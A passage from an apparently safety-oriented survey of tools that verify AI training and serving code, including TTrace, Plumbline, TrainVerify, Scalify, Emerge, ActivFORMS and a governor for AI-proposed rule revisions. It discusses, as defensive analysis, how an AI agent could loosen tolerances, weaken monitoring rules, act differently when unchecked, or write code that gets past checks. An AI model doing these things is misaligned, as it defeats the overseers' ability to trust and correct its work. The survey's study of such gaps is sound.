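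TTrace detected 11 known bugs in NVIDIA's widely used training framework Megatron-LM and a companion library, along with three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. With one known bug, the loss took over 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run, while TTrace detected the bug in 54 seconds. But a passing result covers only the model and settings tested, and the model, or a smaller version of it, has to fit on a single device.

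### Plumbline's checks, from data to served model

Both tools concentrate on the computation inside training. Plumbline (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Amazon uses in production, covers more of the pipeline, from the training data to the model that users receive. It is meant to find faults before a team commits GPUs to a long run, more than to monitor the run itself. Each check compares one part of the pipeline with a reference that the code under test did not produce.

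| Part of the pipeline | Reference | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Software environment | versions the framework declares | exact match |
| Communication between GPUs | results from a formula | exact match on every GPU |
| Training data | official conversation format and text encoding | exact match on every row |
| Building and loading the model | official settings and weights | exact match |
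| Gradients from one step | the released model's own implementation | difference within measured noise |
| Loss and weight update | high-precision recalculation | exact or within rounding |
| Saving and resuming | state at the moment of saving | every bit identical |
| Export and serving | original released model | identical weights after a step that changes nothing, and equal behaviour |
| Whole run | published training recipe | the run follows the recipe and stays stable |

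Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. To test the export code, it trains for one step with the learning rate set to zero. The weights should not change, so the exported file must match the original bit for bit.

Plumbline also tests some of its own checks. When a check's tolerance could hide a particular fault, Plumbline plants that fault in a copy of the data and passes the real run only if the check catches the planted fault. If it can't complete a comparison, it reports an inconclusive result rather than a pass.

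### The gradient rule

The check on gradients cannot demand an exact match. It takes the first few layers of the model and trains them for one step in the framework. It then repeats the step on an ordinary processor with the reference implementation, in higher precision and without splitting the model. For each group of layers, it computes

s = ||g − g_ref|| / ||g_ref||

where *g* is the framework's gradient, *g_ref* is the reference gradient, and ||·|| is the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. So *s* is the size of the error relative to the size of the correct gradient.

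Plumbline measures two kinds of noise with the same formula. F₁ is the difference between two runs of the same unchanged training recipe, and F₂ is the difference between a low-precision and a high-precision run of the reference. The group fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂).

For example, suppose F₁ = 0.002 and F₂ = 0.005, so the limit is 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. Suppose also that the reference gradient for a group of three weights is (3, 4, 0.01), which has a length of almost exactly 5.

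| Framework's gradient | Length of the error | *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.03, 4.04, 0.01) | 0.05 | 0.01 | pass |
| (3, 4.2, 0.01) | 0.2 | 0.04 | fail |
| (3, 4, 0.08) | 0.07 | 0.014 | pass |

In the last row, the third weight's gradient is eight times too large, but the group passes because that weight contributes so little to the total. Plumbline did find a real fault of this size in the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where certain weights received eight times their proper gradient when the framework split each layer across eight GPUs. The rule catches such a fault only if the affected weights contribute enough to their group's total.

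Wen and colleagues examined the factor of four on three of the models. In runs of the unchanged recipe with no known defect, *s* was at most 3.44 times the larger noise level. In steps that had a known defect and failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times that level. The 3.44 maximum is reassuring about false alarms, but the 4.35 minimum is little evidence about missed faults, because it covers only steps that failed, and a step fails only if its ratio is above 4. A defect that produced a ratio of 3 would have passed and been left out.

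### Sixty-one problems

In September and October 2026, Amazon used Plumbline to check 13 combinations of five newly released models and three frameworks. Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. For 42 of the 61, developers have fixed the problem or reported it to the project responsible. Amazon's team was the first to raise eight of those 42.

Checks that compared a part of the pipeline with a reference were the first to detect 29 of the 32 silent problems, and reading the code revealed two more. The trial training runs were the first to detect 21 problems, but only one of these was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed their trial.

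Some of the silent faults were severe. In one, the loading code for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of a table in each of the model's 32 expert components. The tables were square, so the swap didn't change their shapes. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell steadily and the trial run passed. In another, the data code for GLM-5.3-Flash excluded the end-of-reply marker from the text the model had to learn, so training never taught the model to stop. In a third, a memory-saving option rounded away small updates, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same.

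These results show that a falling loss is weak evidence of a correct run. We can't calculate from them what share of silent faults Plumbline finds, because nobody knows how many there were.

### An agent runs the checks and fixed rules judge them

A full scan involves many settings and reruns, so Amazon has a coding agent operate Plumbline. The agent reads the framework's documentation, chooses the settings to test and the order of the jobs, runs the checks, and looks for the cause of any failure. It cannot choose how to judge a result, because each version of Plumbline fixes the checks and their pass conditions. A new check enters the next version only if a human reviewer accepts it.

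The reviewer sets the task, approves the agent's plan, and decides on critical changes, such as a fix that would alter what a check tests. When the agent reports a problem, a second agent reconstructs the finding from the raw records before the reviewer confirms it.

This is a sensible division for AI-written changes, because an agent that could loosen a tolerance could make its own code pass. But the agent can still influence the outcome, since a fault can escape if the plan omits the setting that triggers it and the reviewer doesn't notice. The review described in the paper also focuses on problems the agent reports, and a missed fault produces no report. Plumbline's trusted base already includes some AI-written code. Coding agents adapt the templates that launch and record the checks for each new framework. Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude Code to help write parts of the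 validation code, and they reviewed and tested all of those parts. The team is moving toward full automation, and its next step is for the agent to propose and test new checks.

### What carries over to AI-written changes

All three tools check what code does, regardless of who wrote it, so they should also help with honest mistakes by an AI system. But their detection rates may be different for AI-written code. TrainCheck's test errors came from public bug reports, probably mostly about human-written code, and AI systems may make different mistakes.

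AI systems also do a lot of work on speeding up training code, where TrainCheck is weakest. This work often involves rewriting kernels or relying on a compiler, but TrainCheck covers only Python code, and its instrumentation interferes with the compiler in PyTorch, the library underneath most training code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes compilers as a critical part of AI software that research on silent correctness bugs has mostly neglected. TTrace and Plumbline are better suited to optimised code because they compare the numbers it produces.

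Another weakness of inferred rules is that they describe past practice. Suppose an AI agent devises a training method that deliberately lets copies of a layer differ for 100 steps and then averages them. The method would break the rule that catches the BLOOM error, even if it worked well. Someone would then have to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong. If the agent that wrote the change makes that decision, the rule no longer constrains the agent.

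A harmful change can also satisfy every rule. Anthropic's reward code that read the model's reasoning could have made all the usual calls in the usual order, kept all copies equal and produced the correct gradient for the reward it gave. Plumbline's check on the loss would not catch this either, because it defines the correct loss by how well the model predicts its training text and has no reference for what a reward should be. If a laboratory used TrainCheck to infer rules from its own faulty runs, those rules could even treat passing the reasoning to the reward code as normal.

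Checking against a reference does not depend on what training runs usually do, but someone has to supply the reference. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent bugs have no universal test of correctness, so each use needs its own test. A poor choice can miss most bugs. Wen and colleagues report that comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that the paper's tool found. Plumbline could not judge the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of its five models, because no suitable reference implementation existed yet. A method that an AI system has just invented would have the same problem. The system could write a reference itself, but the same misunderstanding could then appear in both versions, and comparing them would not reveal it.

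Tolerances also let some errors through. In the example above, an error with *s* = 0.01 passes whether it is random or pushes the weights in the same direction at every step. Random errors tend to cancel out, but errors in the same direction can add up over thousands of steps. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise numerical tolerances for this reason in *OpGuard*. Their system, which ByteDance uses, looks for the first operation at which two runs differ by even one bit. It has helped diagnose 20 faults in production, including some that experts had worked on for days without success.

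Exact comparison suits a change that should not affect the arithmetic, such as a reorganisation of the code. An optimisation that adds numbers in a different order would fail to match even if it were correct, so checking it requires some tolerance.

These systems are designed to catch accidental errors, and their tests don't show whether they would catch code written to get past a check. TrainCheck's instrumentation runs inside the program it observes, so that program is part of its trusted base. TTrace examines one iteration, and Plumbline's gradient check examines one step of a few layers. Extending either result to a months-long run assumes that the code behaves the same way when it isn't being checked. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary bug, but it would be in doubt if an AI system were trying to influence its successor.

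## TrainVerify: proving that the running code computes the specified model

Developers usually define a language model as if it would run on one enormous processor. This definition is fairly short, and people can check it line by line. But the actual training run splits the work across thousands of GPUs. Different groups of GPUs process different training examples, and each group divides the model's layers among its GPUs and also splits individual layers across several of them. The training code has to cut up the model's tables of numbers, send each piece to the right GPU and combine the results at the right moment.

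Mistakes in this splitting are common, and many are silent. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 of them in the public records of three training systems. Tests are unreliable at catching them, because nobody can run the full model on one GPU to get a reference result, and a smaller test can miss a bug that appears only at full scale. TrainCheck and Plumbline check particular runs or steps for such errors. TrainVerify tries to prove, before training starts, that the split version computes the same thing as the definition for every possible input.

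### The definition as the specification

Let *f* be the single-processor definition and *g* the split version. TrainVerify has to prove that

g(x) = f(x) for every input *x*.

TrainVerify represents both as computation graphs, in which each node is an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and each connection carries a table to the next operation. The graph of *g* is the execution plan, which covers one complete training iteration, including the predictions, the gradients and the weight update.

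TrainVerify replaces the numbers in both graphs with symbols and the operations with formulas. It also needs a record, which Lu and colleagues call the lineage, of how each table in *f* corresponds to pieces in *g*. The pieces may be copies of the table, slices to join together, or partial results to add up. TrainVerify uses the lineage to work out which equations should hold.

It then passes these equations to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas. The solver looks for values that make the two sides of an equation differ. If it proves that none exist, the equation holds for every input. Any values it does find give developers a counterexample.

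### A matrix product on two devices

Suppose a layer multiplies a row of four inputs by a column of four weights:

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + x₄w₄.

Device A holds the first two inputs and weights, and device B holds the other two. Each device computes its part of the sum. The devices must then add their partial results and both keep the total, an operation called all-reduce.

| | Device A | Device B |
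|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Weights | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Partial result | 17 | 53 |
| Result with the all-reduce | 70 | 70 |
| Result if the all-reduce is missing | 17 | 53 |

According to the lineage, each device should end up with a copy of *y*. Without the all-reduce, the equation for device A becomes

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + x₄w₄,

which is false whenever x₃w₃ + x₄w₄ is not zero. The numbers in the table are one counterexample.

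A numerical test would easily catch this error but could miss a similar one. Suppose the devices should average their results instead of adding them, and they hold 2.01 and 1.99. The correct value is 2.00, so skipping the average changes each result by only half a per cent, which looks like rounding error. The solver would still catch the mistake, because *a* = (*a* + *b*)/2 is false whenever *a* and *b* differ, even slightly.

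### Making the proof small enough

A solver cannot handle a whole language model because the formulas grow too large. TrainVerify therefore cuts both graphs into matching stages at points where the lineage links their tables. If each stage of the plan matches its counterpart for all inputs, the whole plan matches the definition. The solver can check many stages in parallel, each on the assumption that its inputs match. Earlier stages must establish that assumption, so the overall proof succeeds only if every stage passes.

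A single stage can still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tables. This works because most operations in a language model repeat one formula at regular positions. In a matrix product C = AB, every entry has the form

cᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖbₖⱼ,

and moving one place along a row or column of *C* moves the inputs by a fixed amount. Two points determine a straight line, and in much the same way, agreement at a corner of the table and one step away in each direction determines agreement everywhere. Lu and colleagues prove this for operations with that regular structure. They also prove a corresponding result for operations that combine a list of numbers into one, such as sums.

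The shrunken tables must still leave at least two terms in each matrix product's sum, or there would be no addition to check. This is why the example above has four terms, two per device, where a real layer might have thousands. Some operations, such as looking up a word's entry in a table, lack the regular structure and need separate treatment.

### What TrainVerify has proved

The largest plans that TrainVerify verified were for Llama3-405B on 8,192 GPUs and DeepSeek-V3-671B on 2,048 GPUs. Verification took 8.0 and 9.0 hours respectively on one 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory, and it did not need the training GPUs. That is a short time compared with a training run that lasts weeks. The DeepSeek plan only approximated how the developer split the model, because the framework that produced the plan could not express the original arrangement.

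| Kind of bug | Example | Does the proof exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | a missing all-reduce | yes |
| Choice of devices | adding results from the wrong group of GPUs | yes |
| Splitting an operation | cutting a table along a dimension that must stay whole | yes |
| Scaling | miscounting copies when computing the loss | yes |
| Scheduling | combining gradients before the last batch finishes | yes, if it changes the result |
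| Buffer updates | updating stored values for only some weights | no |
| Memory layout | wrong alignment or padding | no |

Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in small plans for Llama3-8B, and TrainVerify detected each one within a minute. They chose the bugs to represent the categories the proof covers, so this result mainly confirms that the tool works as designed. The new faults it found are better evidence of its usefulness. In one, example code in the training framework nnScaler split a long text between GPUs but restarted the position numbering in each part. The framework's developers confirmed the fault.

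The proof has a large trusted base. It assumes that the definition is correct and that the kernels, communication libraries and chips carry out the plan correctly. Lu and colleagues rewrote 40 operations as formulas by hand, and an error in any of them could invalidate a proof. nnScaler generates both graphs, so if it translates the developer's code incorrectly, the same mistake could appear in both graphs and go undetected.

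The graphs also omit some of the running code. TrainVerify treats the optimizer as a simple local update and does not check its internal workings. The BLOOM bug was in the optimizer, so TrainVerify would probably have missed it.

Developers can also declare deliberate approximations. Training code for models like DeepSeek-V3 often saves time by restricting which machines a piece of text can be sent to. TrainVerify can ignore this restriction, but its proof then applies to a slightly different plan from the one that runs.

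### Equivalence checks for inference code

Inference code has the same problem, and engineers change it constantly to make models faster and cheaper to serve. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the work doesn't need a solver, because large parts of the two graphs are identical. The paper's tool, Scalify, relies mainly on rewrite rules. One such rule is that if two devices each multiply their share of a split matrix, adding the results gives the full product.

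Scalify stores what it has established in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Each rule can merge two groups, which can let more rules apply. If the final outputs of both graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. If they don't, Scalify points to the lines of source code where the match first fails.

Scalify verified an inference graph for Llama-3.1-405B, split over 32 processor cores, in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues say TrainVerify can take days on this model, but the final TrainVerify paper reports eight hours for a full training iteration on 8,192 GPUs. The two tools verified different workloads, so their times are weak evidence of which method is faster.

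Scalify detected 17 of 19 recreated known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software for running models on its own chips. The two bugs it missed arose outside the graph. A pass is reliable if Scalify's rules are correct, but it may fail to verify a correct graph if it lacks a rule that the proof needs. The rules are about 6,500 lines of handwritten code and are part of Scalify's trusted base.

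Rules are harder to write in advance when two teams have implemented the same model independently. Many developers treat Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference for open models but serve them with vLLM, a faster program that organises the computation differently. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool for comparing the two. Emerge runs both versions on the same input and looks for intermediate results that match to within about 1%. It treats each match as a hint and proposes a general rule that would explain it.

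Emerge then tries to prove the rule with a solver. If the rule involves a kernel the solver cannot analyse, Emerge tests it on random inputs instead. Across five models, it proved 64 of the rules it used and only tested the other 22. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two versions of each model are fully equivalent. This is stronger than the evidence supports, because the equivalence of the whole model depends on the tested rules, including those for attention, the operation by which a model relates different parts of a text.

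Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs, compared with seven for TTrace, and found eight new ones that developers confirmed. One of the new bugs was that vLLM lacked an adjustment that an early Qwen model needs for long texts. vLLM still gave correct results on short inputs, so an ordinary test would probably have passed. Emerge can miss such bugs too, because it examines only the code that its inputs trigger. Two of the three known bugs it missed were in branches that never ran.

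### Equal in algebra, different on a chip

TrainVerify treats numbers as exact real numbers, so it ignores rounding, which can change a result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 1) − 1000 gives 0, because 1001 rounds to 1000, while (1000 − 1000) + 1 gives 1. The two expressions are equal in algebra, so a proof over the real numbers would allow either to replace the other.

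This is partly an advantage, because the proof needs no tolerance and can detect a missing average that would look like noise in a numerical test. But it would also accept an optimisation that is algebraically correct and loses most of the precision. An AI-written speed-up that reorders arithmetic therefore needs both a proof of the algebra and a separate numerical check, such as TTrace's, which uses a measured tolerance.

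### Compiler bugs below the proof

A compiler bug can make even a correct plan produce wrong results. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* examines 116 confirmed compiler bugs that caused silent errors. Such bugs accounted for 19.2% of the issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, almost as many as crashes. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from training properly.

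A small example from the study shows how a test can miss such a bug. A program stored the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and returned the next number each time it ran. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the compiler had reused an earlier version of the graph even though the program's position in the list had changed. The error first appeared on the fifth run, and most existing testing tools run a compiled model only once.

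Five leading tools for testing such compilers together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the study's benchmark. The researchers then built a tool that uses a language model to modify existing tests. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 new bugs it found, which suggests that many more remain.

Some of these bugs can also affect the verification tools. Of the 116 bugs, 23 arose where the compiler turns a Python program into a computation graph. Emerge gets its graphs from the same component, TorchDynamo. If TorchDynamo translates a program incorrectly, Emerge can produce a valid proof about a graph that does not match the program. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

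### Anthropic's three serving faults

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its serving infrastructure and explained them in a public report, reproduced in learn-anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some output. The third fault involved the compiler for those chips.

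A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The serving code then keeps only the most likely candidates and chooses among them. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these candidates. For some configurations, the compiler translated this method incorrectly, so the most likely token could be missing from the candidates.

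Differences in precision made the fault harder to understand. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could disagree about which token was most likely. An earlier workaround for this disagreement had hidden the compiler bug, which appeared once engineers replaced the workaround with what they thought was a proper fix. The symptoms also changed with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32-bit numbers.

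A real-number proof of the serving code would not have caught this error, because the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of a calculation are identical in real arithmetic and the mistranslation happened below the computation graph. Directly comparing the approximate method with an exact one, on the same chips in the affected configuration, could have exposed it.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company explains that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A bad token may make a sentence less clear without changing the final answer, and a test that scores only the answer will miss it. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, which outside commentators saw as a large part of the difficulty (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic's privacy rules added to the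 delay by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

More capable models may recover from such mistakes more often, which would make evaluation scores an even weaker check on the code that runs them.

### When the change is to the specification

Equivalence proofs are useful when an AI system must make code faster without changing what it computes. The old definition stays fixed, and a gate can reject any new plan that isn't proved equivalent to it. As with Plumbline's pass conditions, the AI system must not be able to edit the definition, the formulas for the operations, the lineage or the list of permitted approximations.

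The proof does not show that the specified objective is safe. If the loss function rewards the wrong behaviour, a verified plan will still implement that loss function correctly on every GPU. The proof holds for every input, but it does not cover the developers' choice of training data or the harness. According to *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026), Anthropic attributed a later month of complaints about its coding agent to changes in the product around the model, including one line in its instructions.

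TrainVerify helps little when an AI system changes the model definition itself. For example, doubleAI's agent can alter a network's objective and architecture during training. TrainVerify could check that the new plan matches the new definition, but the proof would succeed whether the new objective was better or worse than the old one.

Comparing the new plan with the old definition can still help. Suppose an agent submits a faster kernel and, in the same change, alters a constant in the loss function. The new plan would not match the old definition, so a reviewer would know that the change was more than an optimisation. Someone would then have to judge whether the new constant was acceptable, because an equivalence proof cannot establish that.

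## ActivFORMS: self-adaptive software that keeps a verified model of itself

Some software has to change its behaviour while it runs because its designers could not predict the conditions it would meet. For example, a cloud platform adds capacity when traffic rises, and a wireless network reroutes messages around interference. The new behaviour is meant to differ from the old, so a proof that the two are equivalent would fail. Verification instead has to check whether the new configuration still meets the system's goals.

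Researchers have worked for more than two decades on how to give guarantees for self-adaptive software. ActivFORMS, a method from 2019, covers the whole process from design to live updates.

### The adaptation loop

A self-adaptive system consists of a managed system, which does the ordinary work, and a managing system, which adjusts it. According to the research roadmap *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), the purpose is to cope with changes that are hard or impossible to deal with before the system runs.

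Most managing systems follow a loop that came out of IBM's research in the early 2000s. It has four components:

- the monitor collects data about the managed system and its surroundings;
- the analyser works out whether a change is needed and what the options are;
- the planner chooses an option and lists the steps;
- the executor carries them out.

The loop's four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge, which holds the goals, the latest measurements and a description of the managed system. The loop is usually called MAPE-K, after the initials of the four steps and "knowledge".

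### Why some checks have to wait

Designers can't check every situation in advance. In *A Learning Approach to Enhance Assurances for Real-Time Self-Adaptive Systems*, Rodrigues, Caldas and colleagues (2018) studied a network of body sensors that must detect a medical emergency within 250 milliseconds. They judged it impractical to check every combination of patient, sensor and setting before release, or to predict which combinations would occur.

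Some checks are also easier once the system is running. At design time, an engineer can only estimate a quantity such as network delay, so must consider many possible values. A running system can measure it, and Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that the analysis then needs to cover only the current state and perhaps a few neighbouring ones.

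To do this, the system needs a model at runtime, which here means a description of itself and its surroundings, not a trained network. The system keeps this model up to date and uses it to decide or check changes. When the system changes, the monitor updates the model, and in some designs an edit to the model also changes the system.

Cheng and colleagues still expect a substantial part of the checking to happen before release, though runtime results can add to it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a live assurance case, an argument for the system's safety that monitors and online tests keep current. When operating data suggests a new adaptation rule for the body sensors, Rodrigues and colleagues go back and revise the verified model to make sure its proven properties still hold.

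### How ActivFORMS works

*ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) applies its method to 15 battery-powered sensors on a university campus in Leuven, Belgium. The sensors measure temperature, detect people and control access to laboratories. They send their data by radio to a central gateway, and the more distant ones relay it through other sensors. Although interference and traffic vary unpredictably, the system has to keep average packet loss over 12 hours at or below 10% while using as little energy as possible.

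Before deployment, a designer describes the loop's four components as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. A model checker called Uppaal then explores every state the automata can reach and confirms a list of properties, including that the loop never gets stuck and that if the planner schedules a change to a sensor's radio power, the executor eventually makes it. These checks took about 1.6 seconds on average. Simplified stand-ins for the real network supply the inputs at this stage, so the guarantee covers only the behaviour that those stand-ins trigger.

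In ActivFORMS, a virtual machine executes the verified diagrams directly, so no programmer has to translate them into code and risk introducing errors. The verified properties therefore carry over to the running system, provided the virtual machine follows the rules of the modelling language. Weyns and Iftikhar call the virtual machine "trusted", but it has been extensively tested, not proved correct. Both the virtual machine and the code that connects the loop to the network belong to the trusted base.

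During operation, the loop runs every 9.5 minutes. Three sensors can each split their packets between two routes in six proportions, which gives 216 (6³) options. The analyser estimates packet loss and energy use for each option under current conditions. The planner discards options with too much estimated loss and picks the remaining one that uses the least energy. If no option qualifies in time, the system falls back to full radio power and sends every packet by every route.

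People can also change the goals while the system runs. A designer writes and verifies new loop models, and an operator loads them. The update manager waits until all four components are idle, then has the virtual machine pause the loop and hold incoming messages. The virtual machine swaps the models, copies the old values into the new ones and restarts the loop. The claim that this update works correctly is again supported by tests, not a proof.

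### How many simulations are enough

ActivFORMS checks the loop exhaustively, but doing the same for the 216 options would take too long, so it uses statistical model checking for them. It simulates each option many times with random interference and traffic, and estimates the probability of losing a packet from how often that happens in the simulations.

The estimate comes with a margin of error ε and a confidence level 1 − δ. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, give a standard formula for the number of independent runs *k* that is always sufficient:

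k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

In the campus experiments, Weyns and Iftikhar chose a margin of one percentage point and 90% confidence, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. The formula gives ln(20) / 0.0002, or 14,979 runs per option. A margin of five points at 95% confidence needs only 738. At a given confidence level, a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, which is one reason ActivFORMS does not handle rare events. A one-point margin is too wide to distinguish a failure that happens once in a million runs from one that never happens.

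To save time, Uppaal's statistical version stops as soon as the interval around its estimate is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues explain that such stopping rules are not sound in general. The interval's width depends on the outcomes so far, so unrepresentative early outcomes can produce an interval that is both narrow and wrong. The stated 90% may therefore be somewhat too high.

The confidence level also applies to each estimate separately, so among 216 estimates at 90% confidence, about 22 could be off by more than a point. The planner is more likely to choose an option close to the loss limit if the option's estimated loss is too low. All of these figures describe the simulation, so they hold for the real network only as far as the simulation resembles it.

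### Results on the campus network

Weyns and Iftikhar ran the real network for 12 hours with ActivFORMS and for 12 hours with each of two other methods. One calculated the probabilities exhaustively for as many options as it could in eight minutes. The other was the common practice of leaving every sensor at full power.

| Method | Options checked per cycle | Average packet loss | Average energy use (coulombs) | Time per adaptation |
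|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivFORMS | 216 | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds |
| Exhaustive checking | about 8 | 6.1% | 13.3 | 8 minutes |
| Full power | none | 2.6% | 17.2 | none |

ActivFORMS met the limit on packet loss with about 27% less energy than the full-power setting. It also did slightly better than exhaustive checking because it gave approximate results for every option, while exhaustive checking gave exact results for only eight.

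In another test, an operator added a limit on delay while the network was running. Average delay fell from 18.6% of a cycle to nearly zero, packet loss rose from 5.8% to 7.1%, and checking took roughly twice as long.

Larger networks are harder to check in time. With 25 sensors there are 7,776 options, and checking them all would take about 26 minutes, well over the eight available. Widening the margin for packet loss to five points and loosening the setting for energy would cut this to six and a half minutes, but five points is a large margin when the limit is 10%.

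### When machine learning narrows the options

A common remedy is to have a trained model discard unpromising options before they reach the checker. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a literature review, lists narrowing the options among six problems that the field uses machine learning to solve. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, worked out how this affects the guarantee.

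One version of the sensor network had 4,096 options. A linear regression predicted the packet loss of each one, and the statistical model checker examined only those with low predicted loss. The checker is as reliable as before on the options it examines, but the regression may have excluded the best one.

If the checker alone has confidence 1 − α, the combined method guarantees only

(1 − η)(1 − α)²(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

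Here η is the chance that the regression does worse on new cases than its theoretical bound allows. The checker's confidence counts twice because the checker also produced the regression's training data. The last factor is the chance that at least one of *n* good options remains after the cut, if each remains with probability *p*.

For example, with α = 0.1, η = 0.05, *n* = 25 and *p* = 0.1, the guarantee falls from 90% to 0.95 × 0.81 × 0.93, or about 71%. The margin of error also grows, because the regression's error adds to the checker's.

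In a test of 200 cycles, the first 30 used for training, the packet loss of the chosen option differed from that of the best available option by 2.1 percentage points on average and 10.4 at worst. The checker's own margin was one percentage point. These errors were within the theoretical bound, so the bound is loose. The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but the system is meant for conditions that change. Gheibi and colleagues tested only one kind of learner in one scenario, so a better learner might make much smaller errors.

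### When an AI system proposes new rules

In all of these systems, people set the goals and the software chooses how to meet them. Guarantees are harder to give when an AI system proposes changes to the specification itself. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) considers this problem for runtime verification.

Suppose a hospital monitor checks that staff respond to low-oxygen alarms in time. Its rule has the form

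A ⇒ B, within [a, b], in at least a share λ of cases,

where A is the alarm, B is the response, and [a, b] is the permitted delay. If staffing changes, responses may slow down and violations pile up. The monitor cannot tell whether the rule is out of date or care has got worse. An AI system with permission to rewrite the rule could end the violations by weakening it.

Lanotte therefore treats the AI system as an untrusted proposer. A separate program, the governor, decides whether a proposed revision takes effect.

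Each alarm creates an obligation, which the monitor checks against the version of the rule in force when the alarm sounded. Suppose the rule allows three time units when an alarm sounds, a revision then extends the limit to eight, and staff respond after six. Under Lanotte's scheme the late response is a failure, whereas it would count as a success if the revision applied to open alarms.

The designer also fixes a core that no revision can alter. The full trigger is "core trigger *or* adjustable trigger", so the rule always applies to core triggers, which might be the alarms that a clinical protocol classes as critical. The full response is "core response *and* adjustable response", so a response never counts as successful without the core response. The AI system can propose changes to the adjustable parts. It can also propose changes to λ and the permitted delay, within limits set by the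 designer. Lanotte proves that both properties of the core hold after any sequence of permitted revisions.

This is not enough, because a rule can cover critical alarms while staff regularly fail to respond to them in time. If critical alarms make up a share *w* of the total, the overall success rate is

p = w × p_core + (1 − w) × p_other.

In a simulated case study, 10% of alarms were critical. Staff responded in time to 60% of critical alarms and 99% of the others, so the expected overall rate was about 95% (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.99). The AI system proposed extending the permitted delay from three units to eight, with a required success rate of 90%. A test of the overall rate accepted this revision after 3,321 alarms. Lanotte's governor, which also tests critical alarms separately, had not accepted it after 30,000.

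The governor uses only outcomes that arise after the AI system has chosen its revision. Otherwise, the system could pick whichever rule happened to fit past data. The old rule stays in force while the governor collects evidence. After *q* outcomes with an observed success rate *p̂*, the governor calculates a cautious lower estimate,

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ_q) / (2q)),

where δ_q is an allowance for error that shrinks as *q* grows, since the governor looks again after every outcome. It accepts the revision only if *L* reaches the required level both for all alarms and for critical ones. The allowances for all future revisions add up to a fixed lifetime total, a form of accounting that some self-modifying agents also use.

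The AI system in these experiments was a small trained model that predicted overall success and was not given the rate for critical cases. Without trying to cheat, such a system can propose a rule that passes the overall test but does badly on critical cases, because it optimises only what it can measure. Lanotte also simulated an extreme case in which every critical response failed. When critical cases made up 5% of the total or less, the overall test accepted the rule in all 200 runs at each share tried, and the governor accepted it in none.

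Protecting rare cases takes a long time. With a 90% requirement and one plausible error allowance, the governor needs at least 928 critical outcomes before a revision can pass, even if all are successes. If 1% of cases are critical, that takes about 92,800 cases. The test is also conservative. In 100 long simulations, a revision with a true success rate of 92% on critical cases never passed.

The certificate covers only the outcomes the governor has collected. Two processes can produce identical records and then diverge, so applying the result to the future requires assuming that conditions stay stable. The evidence also shows only that the process meets the new rule, not that the rule is good. A deadline of eight time units is easier to meet than one of three, and only the designer's limits prevent a revision from allowing a dangerous delay.

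For AI pipelines, this scheme could help when an agent's new training method breaks an inferred rule, as in the TrainCheck example, where the method averages copies of a layer only every 100 steps. Developers could put "the copies are equal whenever the system saves the model" in the core and let the agent propose how many steps to leave between averages, up to a maximum. The evidence would then show whether the copies become equal on time, but not whether the method trains a good model.

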